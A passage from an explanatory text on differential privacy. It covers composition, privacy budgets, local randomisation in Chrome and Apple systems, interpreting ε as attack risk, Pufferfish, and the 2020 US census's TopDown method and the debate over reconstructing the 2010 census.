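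To see why, let g be any calculation on the mechanism's output. The result of g falls in a set S exactly when the mechanism's output falls in the set T of values that g turns into members of S. The definition limits the probability of every set, including T, so the same limit applies to S. If g uses its own random numbers, the argument holds for each draw and therefore for the average over all draws.

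The calculation must not use the confidential records again. Suppose an official compares each noisy count with the true one and redraws the noise whenever the error is more than 10. The official will never publish 422.5 if the true count is 412, but might if the true count is 413. The ratio of these two probabilities is infinite, so the procedure has no finite ε, even though each draw of noise was correct.

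Post-processing can make results less accurate, even though it can't weaken privacy. For example, replacing negative counts with zero removes errors in one direction only. If the corrected figures for a thousand villages with few or no cases are added up, the total will be too high, whereas the errors in the raw noisy figures would mostly have cancelled.

### Spending a budget

The employer in the differencing example could defeat the noise by asking the same question 10,000 times and averaging the answers. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this for a single mechanism used over and over, but it does give the price. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, proves the basic rule in a few lines. If k mechanisms use independent random numbers, the probability of a whole list of outputs is the product of the separate probabilities. Each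 ratio between neighbouring datasets is at most e^(εⱼ), so the ratio for the whole list is at most

e^(ε₁) × e^(ε₂) × … × e^(ε_k) = e^(ε₁ + … + ε_k).

The values of ε for successive questions add up. At ε = 0.1 per question, 10,000 questions bring the employer's total ε to 1,000. A data holder who allows a total of 1 stops answering after ten questions.

This total is the privacy budget, and the holder has to decide how to divide it. With ε = 1 for ten counts, an equal split gives each count 0.1 and noise with a scale of 10. If one count matters far more than the rest, the holder could give it 0.55 and the others 0.05 each. The noise then has a scale of about 1.8 for the important count and 20 for each of the others. The mathematics doesn't determine which counts should be more accurate, so somebody has to decide, as the US Census Bureau did for the 2020 census.

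The rule still holds when an analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, for example by asking about a county's towns because the county's result looked odd. Dwork and colleagues show that the holder can keep a running total of ε and refuse any question that would take it over the budget. A refusal normally risks revealing something about the data, but here the decision depends only on the ε values of the earlier questions and the new question, which the analyst also knows.

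Composition also applies across organisations. If two hospitals each publish statistics with ε = 0.5, patients who use both have a combined ε of at most 1, even if the hospitals don't coordinate. This is less reassuring for someone whose records are held by dozens of companies, because each company tracks only its own total.

### Why the total grows more slowly than the sum

Adding the ε values gives the worst-case privacy loss, and no better rule exists for pure differential privacy. Steinke demonstrates this with k counts that all rise by one when a certain person joins the dataset. The ratio of probabilities is largest when all k noise values are positive, which happens with probability 2⁻ᵏ. For 100 counts that is less than one in 10³⁰, but under the pure definition ε must still be large enough to cover that outcome.

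To measure what usually happens, researchers use the privacy loss of an output y:

ln( Pr[M(x) = y] / Pr[M(x′) = y] ).

The privacy loss is positive when the output y is evidence for the true dataset x over its neighbour x′, and negative when y is evidence for x′ over x. The loss is a random variable because y is random. Pure differential privacy requires it to stay between −ε and ε. When a holder publishes several results, the total loss is the sum of the separate losses, so positive and negative losses partly cancel.

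Smith works this out for randomised response, in which a person gives a true yes-or-no answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1). At ε = 0.1, that probability is about 52.5%, so the loss is +0.1 slightly more than half the time and −0.1 otherwise, and averages only 0.005. Over 100 independent answers, the total loss averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 1. A total of 10 would require all 100 losses to be positive.

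Other mechanisms behave in much the same way. Once a holder sets aside events with a total probability of at most δ, the average loss per mechanism is roughly ε² or less, which is far smaller than ε when ε is small. The random part of the total grows only with the square root of the number of queries. Advanced composition turns this into a guarantee. For k mechanisms with a pure guarantee of ε each, the combination satisfies approximate differential privacy with any chosen δ and a total ε of

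ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

The first term allows for random variation, and the second is the largest possible average loss. If each mechanism has its own δ, the overall δ also includes k times that amount.

| Queries | ε for each | Simple addition | Advanced composition, δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 21.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 5.8 |

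An older and still common form of the theorem leaves out the division by e^ε + 1 and gives a total of about 6.3 for 100 queries at ε = 0.1. With either form, the saving over simple addition is modest for 100 queries and very large for 10,000 queries with little privacy loss each. For ten queries, the formula gives a higher total than addition, and the holder can use whichever total is lower.

The formula covers every possible mechanism, so it overstates the privacy loss for many real ones. Calculations for a specific kind of noise give lower totals, which matters a lot in model training because the same noisy step may run thousands of times.

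### When each person adds the noise

All of this assumes a trusted holder who sees the true records, which is called the central model. In the local model, each person randomises their own data before sending it, so the collector never has the true answers. Stanley Warner's randomised response, a 1965 method for interviews about embarrassing or illegal behaviour, works this way.

*RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes two versions of randomized response with fair coins. In the simpler one, a person secretly tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads and tells the truth if it lands tails. Anyone who says yes can attribute the answer to the coin. But someone whose true answer is yes never says no, so a no reveals that the true answer is no, and this version has no finite ε.

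To fix the problem, a person who gets heads tosses again and answers yes or no according to the second toss. A person now gives the true answer with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, as in the earlier example of randomised response, so ε is again ln 3.

This protection reduces accuracy, because everyone adds noise and the collector's total includes all of it. The next table compares the two models for a count at ε = 0.5.

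| People | Standard deviation, central model | Standard deviation, local model | Local error as a share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8 | 20 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 2.8 | 198 | 2% |
| 10 million | 2.8 | 6,259 | 0.06% |

The local error grows with the square root of the population, so it is proportionally smaller in larger populations. At this ε, a survey of a town would be too noisy to be useful, but a company with tens of millions of users can still estimate common behaviour well. This helps explain why browser and phone makers were among the early users of the local model.

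Repeated surveys can reveal a person's true answer here too. Suppose someone answers the same question 100 times, flipping fresh coins each time, and says yes 75 times. Each yes multiplies the odds that the true answer is yes by 3, and each no divides them by 3. Together, the 100 answers multiply the odds by 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, so the true answer is almost certainly yes.

RAPPOR, which Google used in its Chrome browser, deals with this by randomising twice. The browser first turns a value such as the homepage address into a string of 128 bits, two of which are normally ones. It randomises those bits and stores the noisy string permanently. For each report, it randomises the stored string again. Someone who collects many reports can eventually work out the stored string, but that string is still noisy. The second round makes it harder to recognise the same browser from one day to the next.

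Google fixed the question in advance, so nobody can reword it to get around the stored answer. Values that change over time are still a problem. If a browser reported its user's age in days every day, it would store a new noisy answer each time, and the related answers together would reveal the age.

Google collected homepage reports from about 14 million Chrome users a day. With the settings that Erlingsson and colleagues give, ε was 0.5343 for one report. By their formula, it was about 2.04 for any number of reports on an unchanged homepage. They found 31 unexpected homepage domains among 8,616 candidates, which was useful for spotting malicious software that hijacks browser settings. Rare homepages stayed hidden from everyone, including Google's security staff. By the researchers' optimistic estimate, a domain needed more than about 14,000 users to show up. Their general rule of thumb,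 which assumes less noise than Chrome used, puts the threshold nearer 37,000.

Apple announced in 2016 that it would use the local model to learn about new words, emoji, links into apps and search hints, but it didn't publish its values of ε. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, found the values by reverse-engineering the code and watching it run. The daily limits allowed two new words at an ε of 2 each, and ten app links, one emoji and one search hint at 1 each, for a total of 16 a day.

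Apple's system renewed the privacy budget every day and carried over any unused amount, so the permitted total ε after 30 days was 480. An ε of 16 allows probabilities to change by a factor of nearly nine million. Tang and colleagues found that app links didn't seem to work on the Mac yet, which reduced the actual maximum there to 6 a day. On iPhones running iOS 10.1.1, the maximum was 14 a day. Tang and colleagues called on Apple to publish its methods and let users adjust the rate of privacy loss.

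Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* defends the company's choices on the grounds that its per-event values match those in the research literature. This is true of values of 1 or 2, but critics objected to the daily and lifetime totals. Apple also removes user identifiers and IP addresses so that nobody can link one person's records. If done properly, this protects users, because an attacker can't combine evidence from reports that can't be linked. But users then have to trust Apple's servers, and the main attraction of the local model is that they shouldn't need to.

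### The limit on one-off releases

Reconstruction attacks already rule out a noisy table that is accurate enough for every question. Dwork and colleagues proved a further limit in 2006: under pure differential privacy, no single release can serve every purpose unless the database is enormous. Suppose each record contains d yes-or-no answers, and a query assigns each person their own list of some of the d questions. The query counts the people who answered yes to an odd number of the questions on their list. One person changes the count by at most 1, so a data holder who receives this query can answer it with noise of scale 1/ε.

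A one-off release must cover every possible set of lists. Dwork and colleagues show that, for at least two-thirds of these sets, a release from a random database where the true count is zero is almost indistinguishable from a release where the count includes everybody. The release is therefore useless for those queries unless the number of people is at least about 2^(d/4), ignoring constants and the effect of ε. With 200 questions, that is about 10¹⁵ people. Publishing a small random sample of the real records would give rough answers to most of these queries, but it does not satisfy pure differential privacy.

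The theorem leaves room for releases with a narrower purpose, since no statistical office will ask such odd questions. In 2008 Avrim Blum, Katrina Ligett and Aaron Roth showed that a single release can answer a huge family of counting queries with an error that is small compared with the population. The number of people needs to grow only with a power of d and of the logarithm of the number of queries. This doesn't contradict the 2006 result, which covers about 2^(nd) queries for n people. The logarithm of that number is proportional to nd, so the number of people required grows along with n and always stays above it.

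Randomised response does much worse. Dwork and colleagues show that even when everyone has the same list, so that only 2^d queries are possible, it fails unless there are at least around 2^(d/3) people. A trusted holder using the method of Blum, Ligett and Roth could answer all of those queries from a single release with far fewer people.

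## What the guarantee promises a person and what it leaves open

A data holder uses ε to calculate how much noise to add. Someone deciding whether to join a study wants to know how much more an insurer or a curious relative could find out if they do. The definition implies two answers, one about an attacker's beliefs and one about an attacker's error rates.

### Odds and error rates

Suppose an attacker knows every record in a clinic's database except Ann's, and thinks there is a 1% chance that Ann has HIV. Those are odds of 1 to 99. When the clinic publishes a result y, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives

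new odds = old odds × Pr[M(x) = y] / Pr[M(x′) = y].

Here x is the database if Ann has HIV and x′ is the database if she doesn't. The two differ in one record, so pure differential privacy under replacement limits the ratio to e^ε. At ε = 1 the new odds are at most 2.718 to 99, a probability of 2.7%. The limit is 6.9% at ε = 2 and 97% at ε = 8. The odds can't fall by more than a factor of e^ε either, so a release with a small ε can't provide strong evidence that Ann doesn't have HIV.

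Another attacker may want to know whether Ann is in the database at all. This attacker picks a set S of results and concludes that Ann is a member whenever the published result falls in S. Let x now be the database with her record and x′ the database without it. The false-alarm rate is Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] and the detection rate is Pr[M(x) ∈ S], so the definition says directly that

detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ.

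With a false-alarm rate of 1% and a negligible δ, the attacker detects Ann at most 2.7% of the time at ε = 1 and 7.4% of the time at ε = 2. At ε = 8 the formula gives a figure far above 100%, so it sets no limit. Swapping the two databases and looking at the results outside S also shows that the attacker must miss Ann at least e^−ε × (1 − false-alarm rate − δ) of the time, which is only 0.03% at ε = 8.

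| ε | A 1% suspicion can rise to | A 50% suspicion can rise to | Highest detection rate with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 88% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 36% | 98% | 55% |
| 8 | 97% | 99.97% | 99.97% |

Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, of whom 100 are in the database, and wrongly accuses about 99 of the other 9,900. At ε = 2, the attacker can correctly identify at most about 7 of the 100 members. The 7.4% figure is the share of members identified, and the 6.9% figure is the share of accused people who are members.

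A positive δ weakens the limit on the odds too, because a few unlikely results can then move them by more than e^ε.

### What a study reveals about people who never joined it

The odds calculation assumed an attacker who already knew everyone else's record, so the odds before the release already reflected whatever the data show about people in general. Real attackers usually learn these general facts from the release itself, and those facts can be damaging.

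*The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurer raises her premiums after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Suppose the insurer raises its estimate of her lifetime risk of lung cancer from 2% to 15%. Her estimated odds rise by a factor of 8.6, even if the study used an ε of 0.1, which allows a factor of only 1.1. The factor of 1.1 limits how much including Mary's record can change the probability of any result of the study. Her premiums would have risen even if she had refused to take part. Dwork attributes the harm to the finding, not to Mary's participation, and adds that the finding may also help Mary by persuading her to quit.

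Many people would expect more from a promise of privacy. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a statistical database that they couldn't learn without it. Mary's insurer breaks that rule. In joint work with Moni Naor, Dwork showed in 2006 that no useful database can guarantee this kind of privacy. The argument needs three premises.

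1. The release is useful. It answers questions whose answers its users could not have predicted, and the uncertainty comes from the data as well as from the added noise.
2. The database contains a secret about someone that attackers can't guess, even after seeing the release. Knowing the secret doesn't make the release predictable either.
3. Attackers may have any other information, including a hint from somebody who knows the whole database.

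Given these premises, there is always a hint that reveals the secret when combined with the release but is useless without it. In one of Dwork's versions, the database yields average heights for different groups, and the hint is that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. Anyone who has the hint and the average can work out Turing's height, even if he is not in the database.

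The proof generalises this by using the published answers as the key to a code. Suppose the secret is the string 0110, and the release answers four yes-or-no questions with 1011, which outsiders could predict no better than four coin flips. The hint is 1101, with a 1 wherever the two strings differ. All sixteen possible secrets fit the hint equally well until the release is published. An attacker can then compare 1101 with 1011 in the same way to get 0110. Real answers are less evenly random than coin flips, so the proof first condenses a longer list of them into a short key. Noise doesn't prevent the attack, because a cryptographic tool called a fuzzy extractor produces the same key from any two sufficiently similar lists of answers.

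Encryption meets a standard very like the one Dalenius proposed because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't. With a statistical database, however, the analyst and the attacker may be the same person reading the same table.

Avoiding the conclusion means rejecting one of its premises. Nobody wants to reject the first, and the second holds for almost any confidential data. The third is also hard to reject. No real informant encrypts secrets with the answers to a health survey, but remarks like the one about Turing's height are common, and a data holder can't know which of them people have heard.

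Requiring only that a release not change beliefs very much does not help either. Dwork imagines an attacker who believes that everybody has two left feet. Any decent survey would greatly change what this attacker believes about every person in the country, without invading anyone's privacy.

Dwork replaced the absolute promise with a relative one. Any given disclosure must be almost as likely without a person's record as with it. She concedes that "a bad disclosure can still occur", but the person's own data will not cause it.

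### When other people's records give someone away

The strongest objection to the relative promise is that other people's records often reveal a person's secrets. Suppose ten people live at Bob's address, and a disease is so contagious that either all ten have it or none do. A health department publishes the number of cases at the address with ε = 0.5, using Laplace noise of scale 2. An attacker thinks there is a 1% chance of an outbreak there.

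A published figure of 10 or more is e^(10/2), or about 148, times as likely with an outbreak as without one, so seeing such a figure raises the attacker's probability from 1% to 60%. If the person's record were unrelated to anyone else's, ε = 0.5 would have kept that probability below 1.7%.

The odds limit fails here because the attacker doesn't know the other nine records and could infer a lot about them from Bob's health. For attackers who don't know the other records, the limit holds only if they could infer nothing about anyone else's status from Ann's or Bob's.

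Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala made this objection in a 2011 paper, *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*. In a lecture with the same title, Machanavajjhala (2012) treats such correlations as a reason to design privacy definitions for particular kinds of data. The "no free lunch" in the title refers to a more general theorem. A useful release must make it possible to tell at least some databases apart, such as one from a healthy town and one from a town with an epidemic. Suppose an attacker is certain that the true database is one of those two, and that Bob is ill only in the second. The release tells this attacker whether Bob is ill. A definition that protected Bob against every attacker, whatever they believed about how records are related, would therefore rule out every useful release.

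Defenders of differential privacy can reply that Bob's own record made little difference. If he had withheld it, the true count would have been 0 or 9, and a published figure of 10 or more would still have raised the attacker's estimate from 1% to 48%. The odds with his record are e^0.5 times the odds without it, as the definition allows. If he is deciding whether to take part, he can expect refusing to do him little good.

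This is a good reply to Bob but a poor one to the household, because all ten residents could reason the same way and together reveal what each of them wanted to hide. If all ten refused, the attacker would learn nothing from the count.

Differential privacy removes Bob's row but not his effects on other people. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST, ask readers to compare the real world with one in which a person lives alone in an off-grid cabin and nobody knows that they exist. If Bob brought the disease home, nobody at his address would be ill in the off-grid world, but the nine people he infected stay in the data when only his row is deleted.

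*Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that with a contagious disease, the only comparison database that poses no risk to Bob may be an empty one. A release that looked much the same as one from an empty database would be useless. The health department could make Bob's address the unit of privacy, but an epidemic that spreads through schools and workplaces is not confined to one address.

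### Pufferfish

In 2012, Kifer and Machanavajjhala proposed an alternative called Pufferfish. The data holder lists pairs of secrets that attackers shouldn't be able to tell apart, such as "Bob is ill" and "Bob is well". The holder also lists probability distributions that describe how the data might have arisen. For every listed pair and distribution, a published result may change the odds between the two secrets by a factor of at most e^ε.

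The holder would list a distribution in which everyone at Bob's address falls ill together. Keeping the factor to e^0.5 then requires noise with a scale of 20 instead of 2. If the holder listed all the distributions in which people's records are independent, and no others, Pufferfish would be equivalent to ordinary differential privacy.

Pufferfish can compare beliefs before and after a release because it drops Dwork's third premise. Its guarantee does not cover an attacker whose beliefs are not on the list, such as someone who has heard about Turing's height. The data holder therefore has to know how diseases spread, or how incomes are correlated within families, before publishing statistics that may be intended to measure those things.

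Pufferfish also has no general composition rule. Bai and colleagues show that a mechanism can leak nothing under Pufferfish when run once but have a good chance of exposing the entire database when run twice.

Suppose three patients have test results that, as far as any attacker on the list knows, are independent coin flips. A mechanism randomly picks either two or all three patients, names them, and reports whether the number of positive results among them is odd or even. One answer reveals nothing about any single patient, because another named patient's unknown result could make the count odd or even. But if one run covers all three patients and another covers only two, the two answers together reveal the third patient's result. Even a single run violates differential privacy, because changing one named patient's result always changes the answer.

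Bai and colleagues prove what a Pufferfish mechanism must satisfy for its ε values to add up. The conditions include inequalities of the same kind as those in differential privacy. They also prove that a mechanism that is differentially private for each entry satisfies Pufferfish with a different, usually larger, ε, and that these Pufferfish values do add up. How much ε changes depends on how strongly one entry can influence the rest. In Bob's household, a differentially private count with ε = 0.05 for each person gives a Pufferfish ε of 0.5 for the household's shared secret.

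A holder who chooses the alternative and plans more than one release therefore ends up using differentially private software with a smaller ε, and still has to supply a believable model of how the records are related. The method is useful for data with a known structure. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on Markov chains, sequences in which each value depends on the one before, and got much more accurate answers than earlier composable Pufferfish methods. But few hospitals could write down such a model for all their patients' records.

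### Choosing ε

No theorem determines which ε is small enough. Dwork calls this a social question, complicated by how privacy losses build up over a lifetime in many databases. In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* she suggested values such as 0.01 or 0.1, and in some cases ln 2 or ln 3 (about 0.7 and 1.1).

Near and Darais describe an ε of 1 or less as a conservative setting that gives strong protection in most cases, but report that many deployments use values between 1 and 20. They say that values near 20 don't always give meaningful protection, though they may in some situations. Researchers who train large models often treat any ε below 10 as acceptable.

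A data holder can choose ε by first deciding how far a suspicion about someone may rise. If a 1% suspicion must never rise above 5%, the odds may grow by at most a factor of 5.2, which gives an ε of about 1.65. But with the same ε, a 10% suspicion could rise to 37%. The holder has to decide which suspicions matter and how much of an increase people should have to accept. Those decisions are no easier than choosing ε directly, but patients and legislators can debate them without knowing the mathematics.

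Some researchers hope that openness about deployments will produce norms. Damien Desfontaines keeps *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, and its main part includes only projects that publish their parameters and their unit of privacy. OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* describes a public register that began with 21 deployments, following a 2019 proposal by Dwork and two colleagues. Altman, Gibbons and colleagues (2025) recommend a shared registry in *A community-driven differential privacy deployment registry* to help the industry agree on best practice. Gary Howarth of NIST said that a registry hosted by the agency would launch around August 2026.

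A register makes it harder for a company to advertise differential privacy while keeping its ε secret, as Apple did. It is less useful for judging which values are safe. If most entries have an ε of 8, that may be only because the organizations listed could not get useful results with a smaller value.

### From ε to attack risks

A better case for large values of ε comes from *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025), which argues that the usual way of translating ε into risk exaggerates the danger. If an attacker has to choose between two equally likely possibilities, the standard formula limits the chance of a correct guess to (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1). At ε = 10 that limit is over 99.99%, which seems to offer no protection.

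The formula is correct, but it must hold for every mechanism with the same ε and δ. Randomised response with ε = 8 gives the true answer 99.97% of the time, so the alarming figure is accurate for that mechanism. A count with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.6 also has an ε of about 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. To keep false alarms to 1%, an attacker can conclude that Ann is in the data only when the published count is at least 2.33 standard deviations above the true count without her. Ann's record adds one to the count, which is 1.67 standard deviations, so the attacker detects her only when the noise is more than 0.66 standard deviations above zero, which happens about 25% of the time.

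So two mechanisms with an ε of 8 can have worst-case detection rates of 99.97% and 25%. With the Gaussian noise, a result can be strong enough to raise a suspicion from 1% to 97%, but only about one release in 27,000 is that strong when Ann is in the data.

Kulynych and colleagues use the whole curve that links each false-alarm rate to the highest possible detection rate. Jinshuo Dong, Aaron Roth and Weijie Su had built a version of differential privacy around such curves, called f-differential privacy, in which f(α) is the lowest possible miss rate at a false-alarm rate of α. The new work applies it to three attacks: singling out a person's record, inferring one attribute and reconstructing all or part of a record. The attacker knows everything except one record and has some idea of what that record might contain. For all three attacks,

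chance of success with the release ≤ 1 − f(chance of success without it).

If a guess about Ann's employer has a 1% chance of being right before the Gaussian count is published, it has at most a 25% chance afterwards. The curve also gives the largest possible increase from any starting chance, which is about 60 percentage points for this count. For state-level figures from the 2020 US census, Kulynych and colleagues put the largest increase at 52 points, compared with more than 99 under the standard analysis.

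These limits are theorems, so they are stronger evidence of protection than the failure of known attacks. SYNTHIA's *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, a 2026 interview with Kulynych and his co-author Jean Louis Raisaro, goes further, saying that values as high as 100 often limit practical attacks well. That claim rests on tests of particular attacks, and someone may invent a better one.

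A more exact calculation gives the holder a better measure of the protection an existing release already has, without adding to it, and the holder may then decide to use less noise. In one experiment, Kulynych and colleagues trained a language model to classify the sentiment of short texts, and allowed an attacker's chance of reconstructing a record to rise by at most 15 percentage points. An older analysis required so much noise that the model was right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing between two labels. Their analysis allowed about 20% less noise for the same limit, and accuracy rose to 70%. The reduced noise left the people in the data somewhat more exposed, though still within the chosen limit.

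The starting point is also open to manipulation, and Kulynych and colleagues warn that an unrealistically low one can make a release look safer than it is. Their example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 shows a related problem. They find that the census release could improve an attacker's accuracy by less than 0.001 percentage points, but someone who guesses that everybody is healthy is already right 99.99% of the time, so accuracy can hardly improve. The few people who have the disease would care more about how much the release could raise suspicion that they have it.

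### Evaluating a claim of differential privacy

Buyers of privacy software face the simpler problem of judging whether a product does what its seller says. NIST gives the example of a vendor who guarantees that its software will make it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. The agency published a draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* in December 2023 and the final version, Special Publication 800-226, in March 2025 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). The guidelines are for buyers and managers as well as engineers.

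The draft arranges the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid, where each part depends on those below it. The value of ε is at the top, just above the unit of privacy. The middle covers whether the algorithms are correct, whether their results are accurate and unbiased, and whether the system is secure. The bottom covers the rules on who can see the raw data, the assumptions about whom to trust, and the risks of collecting the data at all. Near and Darais say that anyone evaluating a claim has to examine every part.

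Suppose a vendor offers a hospital a query system with ε = 1. The hospital should first ask for δ and the unit of privacy, and whether the 1 is the total for all queries or the amount for each one. It should then ask about the software, because a programming error can leave out part of the noise, and a query that takes longer to run when a certain patient is in the data can reveal that patient's presence through the delay alone. The hospital also has to consider what else it publishes. If its annual report gives an exact count in addition to the system's noisy ones, the releases together have no finite ε.

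The security of the raw records may matter most to the patients. In the central model, the hospital still holds every true record, and a thief who copies the files gets the data without any noise.

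## Differential privacy in the US census

The US census is the main test of differential privacy as a standard for public statistics. States draw voting districts from the Census Bureau's counts, so the Bureau has to publish figures for areas as small as a city block. But Title 13, the federal census law, forbids any publication from which someone could identify "the data furnished by any particular establishment or individual". An employee who breaks confidentiality can go to prison for up to five years. The law sets no numerical limit on the risk of identification and makes no exception for harmless facts.

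From 1990 to 2010 the Bureau relied mainly on swapping. It picked some households, favouring ones that stood out in their neighbourhood, and exchanged their records with those of similar households elsewhere in the state. If a block's only Korean family had two adults and two children, the published tables might place that family in another town and put a different family of two adults and two children in its home. Each pair of households had the same number of people and the same number of adults, so swapping did not change any block's total population or voting-age population. The Bureau kept the share of swapped households secret, so users of the tables could not calculate the error that swapping caused, and many treated the counts as exact.

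### Reconstructing the 2010 census

The Bureau published billions of counts about the 309 million people in the 2010 census. Dinur and Nissim's theorem suggested that so many accurate counts might reveal the underlying records, and the Bureau's own researchers tried to recover them. For each block, their software searched for a list of people, each with a sex, age, race and ethnicity, that would produce all the published counts.

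John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, gave the results in a sworn statement in 2021. Of the reconstructed records, 46% exactly matched a confidential record on block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. The share rose to 71% if the age could be off by a year. To attach names, the researchers looked up each record's block, sex and age in commercial databases and found a possible name for 138 million people. They confirmed 52 million of these matches against the confidential files, which is 17% of the population and 38% of the proposed names. With names and addresses as good as the Bureau's own, the number of confirmed matches rose to 179 million.

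Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, demographers at the University of Minnesota, objected that the Bureau's experiment had no control group. In a block of 300 people, a random age and sex will usually match somebody, and would do so about 85% of the time if there were 160 equally common combinations. Ruggles and Van Riper simulated this for blocks of realistic sizes in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022) and found a match 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on the block would be right for 77.8% of people. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, so guessing without solving any equations would come close to the Bureau's 46%.

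This is a serious objection to the headline figure. An attacker who proposes 138 million names, gets most of them wrong, and cannot tell which ones are wrong has learned little about any one person. The Bureau should have published a baseline from the start.

Abowd and colleagues answered in *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023), using 34 published tables and grouping ages into the 38 ranges that the Bureau had published for blocks. In 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker could verify from the published tables alone that the reconstruction was perfect. They then looked at people in those blocks who were the only person on the block with their age and sex, and whose race and ethnicity differed from the block's most common. Guessing the most common category would be wrong for all of them. The reconstruction gave the race and ethnicity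 of 3.4 million of them with 95% accuracy.

These people are about 1% of the population, far fewer than the earlier results implied, but they are the ones swapping was supposed to protect. An attacker still needs their name, address, age and sex from another source, and may already know their race. Ruggles and other critics also argued that the Bureau had stretched the law, Title 13. In their reading, it forbids revealing whose record is whose but not inferring someone's characteristics from tables. The Bureau read the law more strictly and decided it could not use the 2010 system again.

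Desfontaines writes in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the Bureau tried several replacements and chose differential privacy because, of the methods that stopped the attack, it kept the statistics most useful. He says the privacy parameters are so large because the Bureau also chose them with usefulness in mind.

### From the nation down to the block

The Bureau's 2020 method, the TopDown algorithm, starts with tables of the population by voting age, ethnicity, 63 combinations of races, and type of residence, such as a household, prison or student dormitory. It makes noisy versions of these tables for the nation, the states, the counties, the tracts (areas of about 4,000 people), groups of blocks and single blocks. The noise comes from a version of the Gaussian distribution that produces only whole numbers.

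Adding up noisy block counts would give poor figures for larger places. If a tract has 50 blocks and each count has noise with a standard deviation of 5, their sum is typically off by about 35. A separate noisy count for the whole tract may be off by only about 2. TopDown therefore computes the national table first, then fits the state tables to add up to it, then the county tables to add up to their states, and so on down to the blocks. At each step it finds the table closest to the noisy figures that has no negative numbers and is consistent with the level above, then rounds the results to whole numbers under the same constraints. Finally, it converts the block tables into a list of artificial person records, which the Bureau uses to produce its publications. All of this is post-processing, so it adds nothing to ε.

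The Bureau divided its budget using ρ (rho), a parameter suited to Gaussian noise. If a table has an L2 sensitivity of Δ and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, then

ρ = Δ²/(2σ²).

The ρ values of separate tables add up, and the total converts to an ε for any chosen δ. For the redistricting data, the first detailed release from the 2020 census, the tables about people had a total ρ of 2.56, which corresponds to an ε of 17.14 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The tables about housing units had an ε of 2.47, which brought the published total to 19.61. Later releases from the same census added to the privacy loss.

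The next table shows how the Bureau split the ρ of 2.56. The Bureau defined neighbouring datasets by replacement, so Δ is √2 and σ is 1/√ρ. The last column gives the noise each count would have had if the Bureau had used a level's whole share on a single census table. It divided each share among several tables, so the noise in each was greater.

| Level | Share of ρ | ρ | Smallest possible standard deviation |
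|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | 2.5% | 0.06 | 3.9 |
| States | 35.1% | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| Counties | 10.9% | 0.28 | 1.9 |
| Tracts | 16.8% | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| Block groups | 30.6% | 0.78 | 1.1 |
| Blocks | 4.0% | 0.10 | 3.1 |

Noise of 3.9 is negligible in a national total, but noise of 3.1 can easily double a block's count of three people or reduce it to zero.

The Bureau kept three kinds of figures exact: the total population of each state, the number of housing units in each block, and the number of group residences of each type in each block. The state totals determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. Publishing exact figures does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε, so the guarantee covers only what the other tables reveal beyond these figures.

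An ε of 17.14 lets the probability of a result change by a factor of about 28 million. Kulynych and colleagues' limit on an attacker's gain, 52 percentage points for the state-level figures, is therefore more informative than the inequality. Some facts about a person are also better protected than the total ε suggests. For example, moving a person from one block to another within the same block group changes only the block-level tables, whose share of ρ converts to an ε of about 3.

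### Noise and bias in small areas

The noise and the later adjustment cause different kinds of error. Suppose an area has three empty blocks and a fourth with 30 people, and TopDown has already fixed the area's total at 30.

| Block | True count | Noisy count | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 30 | 28 | 27 |

Raising block 2 to zero adds three people, so the program takes one from each of the other blocks. If the sign of all the noise is reversed, the noisy counts become −3, 3, −2 and 32, and the program adjusts these to 0, 0.5, 0 and 29.5 before rounding. Across the two cases, the noisy count for block 4 averages 30, the true count, but the adjusted count averages 28.25. The adjustment moves people from populated places to empty ones, and averaging over repeated runs does not remove this bias.

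*The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting* (2021), by Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, examined the effect on voting districts. Before the real release, the Bureau had run TopDown on the 2010 census so that users could compare the results with the old tables. Kenny and colleagues found that TopDown systematically undercounted racially or politically mixed precincts. Noise with an average of zero can't cause a systematic undercount, so the pattern had to come from the adjustment or from the way the Bureau had tuned it. They also warned that states could no longer be sure of giving districts equal populations, as the courts' "one person, one vote" rule requires.

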